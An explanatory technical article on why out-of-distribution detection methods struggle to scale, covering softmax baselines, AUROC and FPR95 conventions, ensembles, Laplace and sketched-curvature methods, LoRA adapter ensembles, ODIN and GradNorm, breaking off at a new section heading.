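# Why many out-of-distribution detection methods do not scale to large models and deployment settings

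## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and what would it mean for it to scale?

A machine-learning model learns from one body of data and then has to handle whatever inputs people give it. An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside the model and gives each input a detector score for how far it lies from the data the model was built for. When the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the input, and the operator can then refuse it, send it to another system or have a person look at it. The usual example is a diagnostic model in a hospital, which without a detector may confidently diagnose a scan unlike any in its training set.

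An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the data the model trained on, or from the inputs that the model's deployer has declared normal. Anything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about forty detectors, found no more exact definition even in the seminal papers and proposed their own. Under their definition, a source of data is OOD if practically all of its probability falls in regions where the reference data has practically none, as with photographs of cars shown to a classifier of animals. This definition is strict, and because it applies to whole sources of data, it does not determine whether a single odd input is OOD. In practice, researchers pick a second data set whose labels do not occur in the first and call it OOD. A detector's results therefore mean little unless we know which second data set it was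 tested on.

### From input to decision

The simplest detector is also the one that nearly every later paper uses as its baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed reading the score straight off the classifier's own output. (The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".) For an input $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes produces $C$ raw scores, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

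$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. A low maximum suggests an unfamiliar input, so subtracting it from one gives a detector score that rises with strangeness:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i(x), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold.

Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat and horse. A clear photograph of a dog produces logits of 4, 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The score is one minus the top probability, or 0.16. A photograph of a teapot produces logits of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, so the top probability is only 0.43 and the score is 0.57. With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.4, the detector accepts the dog and flags the teapot. To choose $\tau$, an operator can run a few thousand inputs known to be normal through the model and use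 the value below which 95% of their scores fall.

The top probability alone is a poor measure of confidence. The softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns small gaps between them into large gaps between probabilities, so even a meaningless input can get a high top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The detector still worked tolerably, because a real digit scored higher than a noise image in about nine out of ten random pairings. The method only needs in-distribution inputs to tend to score higher than out-of-distribution ones. It is also a post-hoc detector, meaning that one can add it to a trained model without retraining.

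### New subjects, new appearances

Researchers distinguish semantic shift, a change in what the input is about, from covariate shift, a change in appearance or style while the subject stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an image example of each. A vision system with no class for bicycles faces semantic shift when it is given an image of a bicycle. The same system faces covariate shift when it has to run at night, because the objects are familiar but the images are dark.

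Semantic and covariate shift also occur in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a topic classifier on fifteen newsgroup subjects and used posts about five other subjects as OOD data, which is semantic shift. They also trained a classifier to separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews by amateurs, then tested it on snippets from professional critics. The snippets are still film reviews but differ in style and length, so this shift is covariate. When an in-distribution input was paired at random with an OOD input, maximum softmax probability ranked the two correctly 75% of the time for the new subjects and 94% for the new style. The two classifiers differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but the result is consistent with the criticism in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that detectors meant to catch new subjects rely heavily on changes of appearance.

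Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such inputs as ID because the classifier ought to be able to handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that a blurry dog is still a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues that an operator may need a warning at night because accuracy is likely to drop. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the model still classifies the altered inputs correctly. A flag discards a good answer if the model is right, but is the only warning if the model is wrong. Whichever view is right, current detectors handle covariate shift badly. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the ID data in their ImageNet test, most detectors got markedly worse at telling ID pictures from hard OOD ones.

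Hard OOD inputs, which closely resemble the ID data, are called near-OOD, and those that plainly do not are called far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, ties these terms to the two shifts. Near-OOD data differs from the ID data only in subject, while far-OOD data also looks obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the benchmark's near-OOD data includes CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of a hundred other things, and its far-OOD data includes handwritten digits and close-ups of textures.

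A text example comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel again, who took a program that labels parts of speech, trained it on newspaper prose, and ran it on weblogs and on tweets. Weblogs read more like newspapers. The detector ranked words correctly in 61% of pairings for weblogs, not far from coin-flipping, and in 80% for tweets. (This is nearness of style, so it fits the everyday sense of "near" better than Yang and colleagues' definition.)

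The "near" and "far" labels become less reliable as the number of classes grows. ImageNet-1K, the standard large image benchmark, has a thousand classes, and it is hard to say what lies "near" so many different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so a finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet is partly true by construction.

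### AUROC, and the two meanings of FPR95

The percentages of correct pairings above are values of a standard measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector gives a random OOD input a more anomalous score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score ID inputs as more anomalous than OOD inputs. Papers often print the AUROC as a percentage.

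Suppose a detector has scored ten inputs, five of each kind:

| Drawn from | Detector scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| ID data | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 |
| OOD data | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

Of the 25 possible pairs of an OOD input and an ID input, the OOD input has the higher score in 23. In the other two, OOD inputs with scores of 0.40 and 0.55 scored below an ID input with a score of 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it doesn't closely reflect how a detector is used, since that requires choosing a threshold.

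FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does fix a threshold. It sets the cut-off so that the detector gets 95% of one class right and then reports the error rate on the other class. Everything depends on which class comes first:

- With ID as the positive class, the threshold must accept 95% of the ID inputs. With only five of them that means all five, so the cut-off has to lie just above 0.60. Two of the five OOD inputs slip under it. FPR95 is 40%, and it counts OOD inputs accepted.
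- With OOD as the positive class, the threshold must catch 95% of the OOD inputs, again all five, so the cut-off drops to 0.40. One normal input, the one at 0.60, now triggers an alarm. FPR95 is 20%, and it counts normal inputs flagged.

Both calculations use the same detector, and the choice of which class counts as positive can even reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose a second detector gives the same scores, except that one ID input moves from 0.30 to 0.50 and one OOD input from 0.55 to 0.65. Its AUROC is also 0.92, but it accepts 20% of the OOD inputs and flags 40% of the ID inputs, so each detector does better under one convention. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

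Two published FPR95 figures for maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal but measure different errors, so their closeness is not evidence of replication. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports 34.7%, the share of OOD images accepted as normal, using cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports 34.9%, the share of normal images flagged as OOD, averaged over several OOD sets.

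While building a ship classifier for an autonomous vessel, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) ran into confusion over whether in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) samples count as the positive class. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, they list which convention well-known papers use and note that these papers cite one another but switch conventions without saying so. The OpenOOD benchmark treated ID as positive in its first version and OOD as positive in version 1.5. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses ID as positive.

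Someone running a service can set the threshold for the ID-positive figure using normal data alone, which is a practical advantage. Setting a threshold to catch a fixed share of OOD inputs requires a sample of the OOD inputs they expect, which is usually unavailable.

### What a detector costs

Neither measure includes the resources needed to compute the score. These depend mostly on four quantities: $p$, the number of parameters in the model; $d$, the number of dimensions in a representation (the vector of internal activations that the model produces for an input); $n$, the number of training examples that the detector keeps; and $C$, the number of classes.

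The unit of computing work is the forward pass, one run of an input through the network. Maximum softmax probability uses only the forward pass the model already makes, plus a search for the largest of $C$ numbers. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, runs the image once, computes gradients back through the network to find how to nudge each pixel so that the top probability rises, and runs the nudged image again. This adds a backward pass and a second forward pass for every input, and the computation in each pass grows roughly in proportion to $p$.

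Other detectors compare the input with the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the model's representations of the training examples and measures the distance from the input's representation to the closest one. A Mahalanobis detector stores only the average representation for each class and a covariance matrix, which describes how the dimensions vary together. It then measures the distance to the closest average, relative to the spread of the training data.

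| Cost | What drives it |
|---|---|
| Extra forward passes | $p$, once for each pass |
| Backward passes | $p$, plus memory for the activations of the layers that the gradients run through |
| Stored numbers | $n \times d$ for a bank of training representations; $C \times d + d^2$ for class averages and one shared table of spread; $p$ for each extra copy of the network |
| Added latency (the user's extra wait) | $p$ where the detector runs the network again; $n \times d$ where it searches the whole bank |
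| Required access | none of the four sizes: the deployer either has the labels, training data, weights or activations, or does not |

Researchers who train their own classifiers can easily overlook how much access a detector needs, because they have full access. A company that rents a model over the internet may see only its answers, which rules out ODIN's gradients and any method that reads activations. Some detectors also need out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's settings on 1,000 images held out from each OOD set they tested. Storing a bank of training representations also exposes the detector to attacks on the privacy of the training data, as Zhang and colleagues note.

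Few papers measure how long detectors take to run, but Zhang and colleagues timed them on batches of 200 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Maximum softmax probability added almost no time to the network's ordinary forward pass. Several more elaborate methods, including nearest-neighbour search, could increase running time by orders of magnitude.

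### Three ways of failing to scale

"Does not scale" can mean that the detector cannot be run for lack of memory, time or access. In Zhang and colleagues' results, three detectors that require special training (CSI, VOS and NPOS) have no ImageNet-1K scores because the team's hardware could not handle them, although VOS and NPOS had run on a 200-class subset of the same images. A laboratory with more computing power could presumably have produced the missing scores, so this kind of failure always depends on the available resources. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, have the same problem with much larger models.

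A detector may also run without trouble but no longer separate in-distribution from OOD data. In the same benchmark, the Mahalanobis detector had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.84 on CIFAR-10 but 0.55 on ImageNet-1K, barely better than guessing. The network and the OOD sets changed along with the number of classes, so we can't attribute the whole drop to scale. Still, maximum softmax probability fell only from 0.88 to 0.76 under the same changes. More hardware would not have helped the Mahalanobis detector, which had already finished its computation.

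The remaining failure is that a detector can separate the test sets well but be unusable on live traffic, which benchmark tables don't show. Hendrycks and colleagues improved their CIFAR-10 classifier by fine-tuning it on a large collection of unrelated images, so that it would spread its probabilities more evenly across the classes on unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC rose to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images, it still flagged 9.5% of the normal ones. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would get 95,000 false alarms a day. The rarer the OOD inputs are, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct.

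## Why are ensembles and parameter-uncertainty methods too costly for large networks?

Many settings of a network's parameters usually fit the same training data about equally well. The resulting networks give similar outputs on inputs like the training data, because they were all trained towards the same targets there, but training does not require them to agree on other inputs. The amount by which their outputs differ on an input can therefore serve as its detector score.

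In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) trained twenty networks of the same design on noisy points from a sine curve, using only inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2. They agreed more closely between 0 and 1, even though that gap had no training points either. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement, because similar networks may all make the same wrong predictions in a gap.

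### Several networks, or one network several times

The direct way to measure disagreement is to train several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five. Each trains on the full data set, starting from different random parameters and seeing the examples in a different random order. Giving each network its own random resample of the data is more traditional, but it made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

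"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" uses "scalable" mainly to mean that the networks train independently, so five machines can train five networks at the same time. An ensemble of five still requires five training runs, five stored models and five forward passes for every input. For a model with 7 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, storage alone rises from 28 GB to 140 GB. Training is the worse problem, because a company that has spent months training one large model is unlikely to repeat the work four times to get a detector, and a deployer who received the model already trained can't repeat it at all.

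Monte Carlo dropout requires training and storing only one model, but it still needs several forward passes per input. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this after training, running the same input several times with different units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it as an ensemble whose members share their parameters. In their tests, deep ensembles matched or beat it.

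### Calculating the disagreement from one network

Instead of sampling other networks, one can take a single trained network and calculate how far its outputs would move if its parameters shifted to other values that fit the training data about as well. Let $\theta^*$ be the $p$ trained parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ the network's $C$ outputs for an input $x$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table with $C$ rows and $p$ columns, and each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one parameter changes. For small shifts,

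$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta^*}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

Now suppose that the plausible parameter values spread around $\theta^*$ with covariance $M$, a $p \times p$ table of how they vary separately and together. The approximation is linear in $\theta$, so the outputs have covariance $J M J^\top$. The diagonal of this smaller $C \times C$ table holds the variance of each output, and adding up the diagonal gives a detector score:

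$$s(x) = \mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\, M\, J(x)^\top\big)$$

$M$ should be large in directions where the parameters can move without spoiling the fit. To find these, most methods start from the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top H(x_i)\, J(x_i)$$

where $H(x_i)$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the outputs. Moving the parameters a short way in a direction $v$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 v^\top G v$, so directions with a large value are stiff and directions with a value of zero are flat.

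There are two common ways to compute $M$ from $G$. The Laplace approximation treats the parameters as normally distributed around $\theta^*$ and sets $M = (G + \alpha I)^{-1}$, where the constant $\alpha$ expresses how tightly the parameters were expected to cluster before training. Local ensembles, a method from Madras and colleagues, give flat directions a weight of one and stiff directions a weight of zero. Madras and colleagues used the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives of the loss, where later work uses $G$. They object to the Laplace approximation because it divides by the curvature, which is unstable in directions where the curvature is close to zero, and those are the directions that reveal an unfamiliar input.

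A model with two parameters shows how both scores work. The model predicts a house's price as $\theta_1 \times$ floor area $+\ \theta_2 \times$ garden size, and its training data are three houses with floor areas of 1, 2 and 3 and no gardens. The Jacobian of the prediction for a house consists of the house's two measurements. With half the squared error as the loss, the diagonal entries of $G$ are $1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2 = 14$ for the floor-area weight and 0 for the garden weight, which the data do not constrain. With $\alpha = 1$, the Laplace score of a house with a floor area of 2 and no garden is $2^2/15$, or 0.27. Adding a garden of size 1 raises it to 1.27. The local-ensemble score is 0 without the garden and 1 with it.

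Madras and colleagues tested whether the score reflects actual disagreement between networks. They trained twenty networks on each of four small data sets and compared the score with the spread of the networks' predictions. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

### The size of the matrix

$G$ has $p^2$ entries, which is four for the house model and $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ for a network with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the storage needed if each entry is a 32-bit number. Using 16-bit numbers would halve every figure.

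| Stored object, for $p$ = 7 billion | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $p$ | 28 GB |
| The full matrix $G$ | $p^2$ | 196 million TB |
| The diagonal of $G$ | $p$ | 28 GB |
| 100 directions | $100p$ | 2.8 TB |

Every practical method therefore approximates $G$. Keeping only the diagonal takes little compute and memory, but it treats the parameters as independent. If the data fix only the sum of two weights, for example, one can rise while the other falls without worsening the fit. The diagonal captures only that changing either weight alone worsens the fit, so it misses this flat direction.

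Another shortcut is to estimate uncertainty only for the last layer's weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, a 2026 paper on how models learn from examples in their prompts, describes this version of the Laplace approximation, which fixes all earlier layers at their trained values. It therefore ignores any uncertainty about the representation those layers produce. If those layers map an unusual input to a representation that resembles those of familiar inputs, the method can't detect that the input is unusual.

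The saving also depends on the number of outputs. A last layer that turns a representation of 3,584 dimensions into scores for four answers has 14,336 weights, and their full covariance takes up 0.8 GB. A layer that scores a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model chooses between) from the same representation has 358 million weights, and their full covariance takes up more than 500,000 TB. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) combined the two shortcuts by applying a diagonal Laplace approximation to the output head of a question-answering model, and found a modest effect on calibration.

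The remaining option is a rank-$k$ approximation, which keeps the $k$ directions with the highest curvature and treats the rest as flat. This works to the extent that the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, and in trained networks it does fall off quickly. But if $k$ is too small, the method treats some high-curvature directions as flat, and the score overstates the network's uncertainty. Each direction is a list of $p$ numbers, so the method stores $kp$ numbers. Madras and colleagues wrote that "the main constraint of our method is space rather than time", and that more directions would have improved some of their results.

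*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduced SCOD, which instead finds the directions by going through the training data once and accumulating a randomly compressed version, or sketch, of the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to $G$. Across six tasks, from wine quality to images from an aircraft's wing camera, SCOD's AUROC often equalled or exceeded that of a five-network ensemble. It still runs into the same memory limit, because the recommended sketch for finding $k$ directions has at least $6k+4$ numbers for every parameter. For 100 directions in a 7-billion-parameter model, the sketch takes up about 17 TB during preparation, six times what the finished directions occupy.

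For larger networks, Sharma and colleagues applied SCOD only to the last few layers, which often improved both detection and speed. On CIFAR-10, applying SCOD to the whole network worked less well than measuring how evenly the classifier spread its probabilities. Early layers respond to generic patterns that occur in almost any photograph, which may be why their curvature adds more noise than signal. Leaving out part of the network therefore doesn't always make detection worse, at least for image classifiers of this size.

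### Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty, step by step

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, set out to remove the $kp$ term. Their method, SLU, computes the local-ensemble score in four steps:

1. **Lanczos iteration.** The algorithm starts with a random list of $p$ numbers, a vector. It multiplies the vector by $G$, removes the components that point along the previous two vectors, rescales the result to length one and repeats this $k$ times. Together the vectors come to cover the stiffest directions. The full $G$ never has to exist in memory, because software can compute its product with a vector for about twice the cost of a gradient. Only the last three vectors have to stay in memory.
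2. **Random sketch.** Rounding errors gradually tilt the vectors away from right angles to one another. The usual cure is to keep all $k$ vectors and correct each new one against them, which brings back the $kp$ memory. SLU instead compresses each vector from $p$ numbers to $s$ as soon as it appears and throws the original away. The compression flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, applies a Fourier transform to spread the information evenly over all positions, and keeps $s$ positions at random. Lengths and angles survive approximately.
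3. **Orthogonalisation.** After the last iteration, SLU makes the $k$ short vectors perpendicular to one another and stores them as a table $U_S$ with $s$ rows and $k$ columns. Miani and colleagues prove that correcting the vectors after compression gives nearly the same result as correcting them before.
4. **Query.** For a new input, SLU computes the Jacobian, compresses each of its rows with the same sketch $S$, and subtracts the stiff part from the total:

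$$\mathrm{SLU}(x) = \|J(x)\|^2 - \big\|U_S^\top \big(S\,J(x)^\top\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. The difference measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the flat directions.

Miani and colleagues state in their abstract that memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, $p$, but a table in the paper gives the memory for a query as $p + s(k+1)$ numbers. The logarithmic growth applies to $s$, which has to grow only with $\log p$ to keep the error within a fixed bound, so the stored table hardly grows as the network does. The separate $p$ comes from the compression, which needs one random sign per parameter. A program could pack the signs into single bits or regenerate them from a seed, but each gradient computed for the query still has $p$ entries. Preparation takes $4p + s(k+1)$ numbers. For 7 billion parameters,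 the $4p$ term is 112 GB, which is large but far less than the 2.8 TB needed for 100 uncompressed directions.

### What the compression gained

Miani and colleagues tested SLU on image networks with about 15,000 to 200 million parameters, giving each method a memory budget of $3p$. Methods that store whole directions could keep three, while SLU could keep 30 to 132. The budget seems to cover only SLU's stored table. On ImageNet, with $s = 20$ million and $k = 30$, the memory formula gives about $4.2p$, including the extra $p$.

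The table shows a selection of the AUROCs. The ensembles have three members, to fit the budget.

| Network | ID data | OOD data | SLU | Diagonal Laplace | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 parameters | handwritten digits (MNIST) | clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 44,000 | clothing | handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 270,000 | CIFAR-10 | house numbers (SVHN) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
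| 270,000 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 3.9 million | faces (CelebA) | dishes (Food-101) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 197 million | ImageNet | eight held-out classes | 0.37 to 0.83 | 0.32 to 0.70 | not run |

SLU beat the other methods on most pairs of data sets, but on the smallest network it ranked clothing as more familiar than digits about three times out of four. The ensemble's weak results on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect the choice of score. Miani and colleagues define uncertainty as the variance of the predictions, whereas Sharma and colleagues, who treated ensembles as the benchmark to match, scored them by the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

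Miani and colleagues did not train an ImageNet ensemble of a 197-million-parameter network because training would have taken too long. They also excluded SCOD because it holds the whole Jacobian in memory at once. For a network of this size with 1,000 outputs, the Jacobian has 197 billion entries and takes up nearly 800 GB. Both methods were impractical even though the network is only about a thirty-fifth the size of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

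SLU could run on ImageNet, but its detection there was uneven. The OOD images came from classes that the team had left out of training. AUROC was 0.83 for volcanoes, 0.70 for parachutes, 0.56 for pineapples and 0.37 for odometers, which is worse than chance. The mean over the eight classes is about 0.62, against 0.58 for ordinary local ensembles. These means are slightly inflated, because the team had held out ten classes but dropped carbonara and menus from the table when no method reached 0.5 on them. All the ImageNet figures come from a single trained network.

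The comparison also omits the detectors that need the least computation, which are scores read directly from the classifier's output. Miani and colleagues left them out because they don't apply to every kind of task. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.88 for one such score, maximum softmax probability, on near-OOD data that included CIFAR-100, where SLU scored 0.54. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the networks and training differ. Still, the experiments don't test whether SLU beats maximum softmax probability, which a deployer would want to know before taking on SLU's gradient computations and preparation stage.

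### One backward pass per word in the vocabulary

SLU's queries take time as well as memory. The Jacobian has one row per output, and each row normally takes one backward pass, so query time grows in proportion to the number of outputs. A query takes ten backward passes for an image classifier with ten classes and a thousand for an ImageNet classifier.

A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary and produces a new set of outputs for each token it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring one position exactly would take 100,000 backward passes. If each took a tenth of a second, the user would wait almost three hours for one token. Miani and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be slow for generative models and point to earlier work that uses only a subset of the outputs. Scoring only the ten most likely tokens would take ten passes, but it would ignore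 how the probabilities of the other tokens might change. Miani and colleagues did not test this on a language model.

The sketch also has to grow with the number of outputs, because the error bound requires $s$ to rise in proportion to $k \times C$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from ImageNet's 1,000 outputs to 100,000 would raise $s$ from 20 million to 2 billion, and a table with 30 directions would take about 240 GB. Smaller sketches may work well enough in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

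### Ensembles of adapters

Researchers who apply these methods to language models mostly leave the large network alone. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight table $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are long, thin tables that share a short side of length $r$, the rank. With $r = 8$, the correction to a 3,584 × 3,584 table can be stored as 57,344 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, trained adapters with 3.8 million parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each adapter takes up about 15 MB, so an ensemble of them adds very little storage. Training also takes less compute, because nobody has to repeat the original training.

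The adapters in an ensemble all start from the same frozen network, so their disagreement must come from how they are set up and trained. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) used a different random seed for each of its five adapters. In *Soft Specialists* (2026), the adapters interact during training. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gave each of five adapters its own rank, learning rate, choice of layers and resample of the data, on models with 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters. Resampling had made Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles worse, and the 2026 experiments don't separate its effect from that of the other differences. The method still needs one forward pass per adapter for every prompt.

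The Laplace approximation benefits less from adapters. The full covariance of 3.8 million parameters would take 57 TB, so Laplace-LoRA, the best-known version, needs further approximations. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that it replaces the exact curvature with the Fisher matrix, then treats each layer separately and represents its curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. This ignores how parameters in different layers vary together. The final score has the same form as before. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, writes the output covariance as $J \Sigma J^\top$, where $\Sigma$ covers only the adapter's parameters.

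Laplace-LoRA still needs gradients when a new input arrives. Samplawski and colleagues ran it on the 7-billion-parameter model, but at 32 billion parameters it needed more than the 80 GB of memory on their graphics card, even with the model stored in 8-bit numbers and one input at a time. At that size they could still run an ensemble of three adapters and Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes. Their own method, ScalaBL, learns a random spread for only $r$ numbers in each adapted layer, which adds 2,064 parameters to the adapter. They described the result as the largest Bayesian language model to date and argued that only ScalaBL could extend to models with over a trillion parameters, though they did not test this. The small parameter count doesn't reduce running time, because ScalaBL draws ten sets of weights for each input and runs the model with each set.

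The experiments measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers but only 80% of them are right, the gap is ten percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on school science questions and then tested on undergraduate chemistry. The average gap was 23 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 24 for Monte Carlo dropout, 19 for the three-adapter ensemble, 17 for ScalaBL and 14 for Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA's advantage was not dependable, however. On another test, where the training and evaluation questions were of the same kind, its gap was 38 points, compared with 10 for ordinary fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model was better calibrated than the smaller one, and the ensemble was often the best method.

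A smaller calibration gap doesn't show whether a score can separate chemistry questions from school science, and Samplawski and colleagues report no AUROC for that separation. All their tasks were multiple choice, and they kept only the scores for the permitted answers. The model therefore had between two and four outputs, so their tests didn't involve the problem of the vocabulary.

Adapters may also miss some unfamiliar inputs. They share everything the model learned before fine-tuning and differ only in what fine-tuning left undetermined. If the frozen network gives an unfamiliar prompt a representation that resembles those of familiar prompts, five adapters may well make similar predictions for it, as Madras and colleagues' twenty networks did in the gap between their training points.

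## How much do detectors cost that run a model more than once per input?

An ensemble of five adapters runs the model five times for each prompt. Other detectors keep a single trained model but compute gradients through it, run it repeatedly, or add a second model. The extra computation per input ranges from one forward pass to ten thousand.

### Gradients at query time

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds two things to maximum softmax probability. One is a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. The other is the pixel nudge described earlier, with a step size $\varepsilon$:

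$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_i p_i(x;T)\big)$$

The step tends to raise the top probability more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between them.

Temperature scaling needs no extra pass. With $T = 1000$, the dog and teapot photographs from the earlier example get top probabilities of 0.33389 and 0.33342, both barely above one third. Their order now depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit, so the temperature undoes the exponential's distortion. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* concludes that temperature scaling generally improves separation more than the pixel step does, so most of ODIN's benefit may come from the part that needs no extra pass.

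The pixel step accounts for most of ODIN's extra compute and memory. Its gradient is computed backward from the output to the pixels, which requires the activations of every layer. Ordinary serving doesn't keep them, because the software can overwrite a layer's output once later layers have used it. Computing a gradient for the input alone takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so ODIN needs roughly the compute of three forward passes. *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020), which sought a detector for small devices, counted the backward pass as a large overhead in both compute and memory. Text adds another obstacle because words can't be shifted by small amounts such as 0.001, so a version for language models would have to shift the vectors that represent them.

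ODIN worked very well on small images. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it cut the share of OOD images accepted from the 34.7% mentioned earlier to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues achieved this by choosing among ten temperatures and 21 step sizes for each OOD set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticizes this use of different settings for different OOD sets and proposes a search that uses only ID data. Liang and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by showing that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly mattered.

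GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), uses gradients with respect to the parameters instead of the pixels. It takes the divergence between the model's output and a uniform output that gives every class a probability of $1/C$, computes how fast this divergence changes with each parameter, and adds up the absolute values. ID inputs tend to get confident outputs, which are far from uniform, so their sums tend to be large. The detector flags inputs with small sums as OOD.

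Applied to a whole network, this would produce $p$ numbers for every input, as many as the model itself stores. But Huang and colleagues got their best results from the last layer alone, where the sum has a simple form. Let $h$ be the representation that enters the last layer. The gradient for the weight that connects $h_i$ to class $j$ is $h_i\,(p_j - 1/C)$, so the absolute values add up to

$$\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{C} \big|p_j - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big)$$

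An ordinary forward pass gives both factors, so GradNorm in its best form needs no backward pass. The gradient is used only to derive the formula. The second factor is 1.02 for the dog photograph and 0.19 for the teapot.

GradNorm takes little compute, but it performed worse on the largest model tested than on the smallest. Huang and colleagues tried it on five ImageNet classifiers from one family. AUROC was 0.84 for the smallest, 0.85 for the next smallest and 0.79 for the largest. They suggest that surplus parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD inputs more alike.

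### Why likelihood can rank the wrong images as familiar

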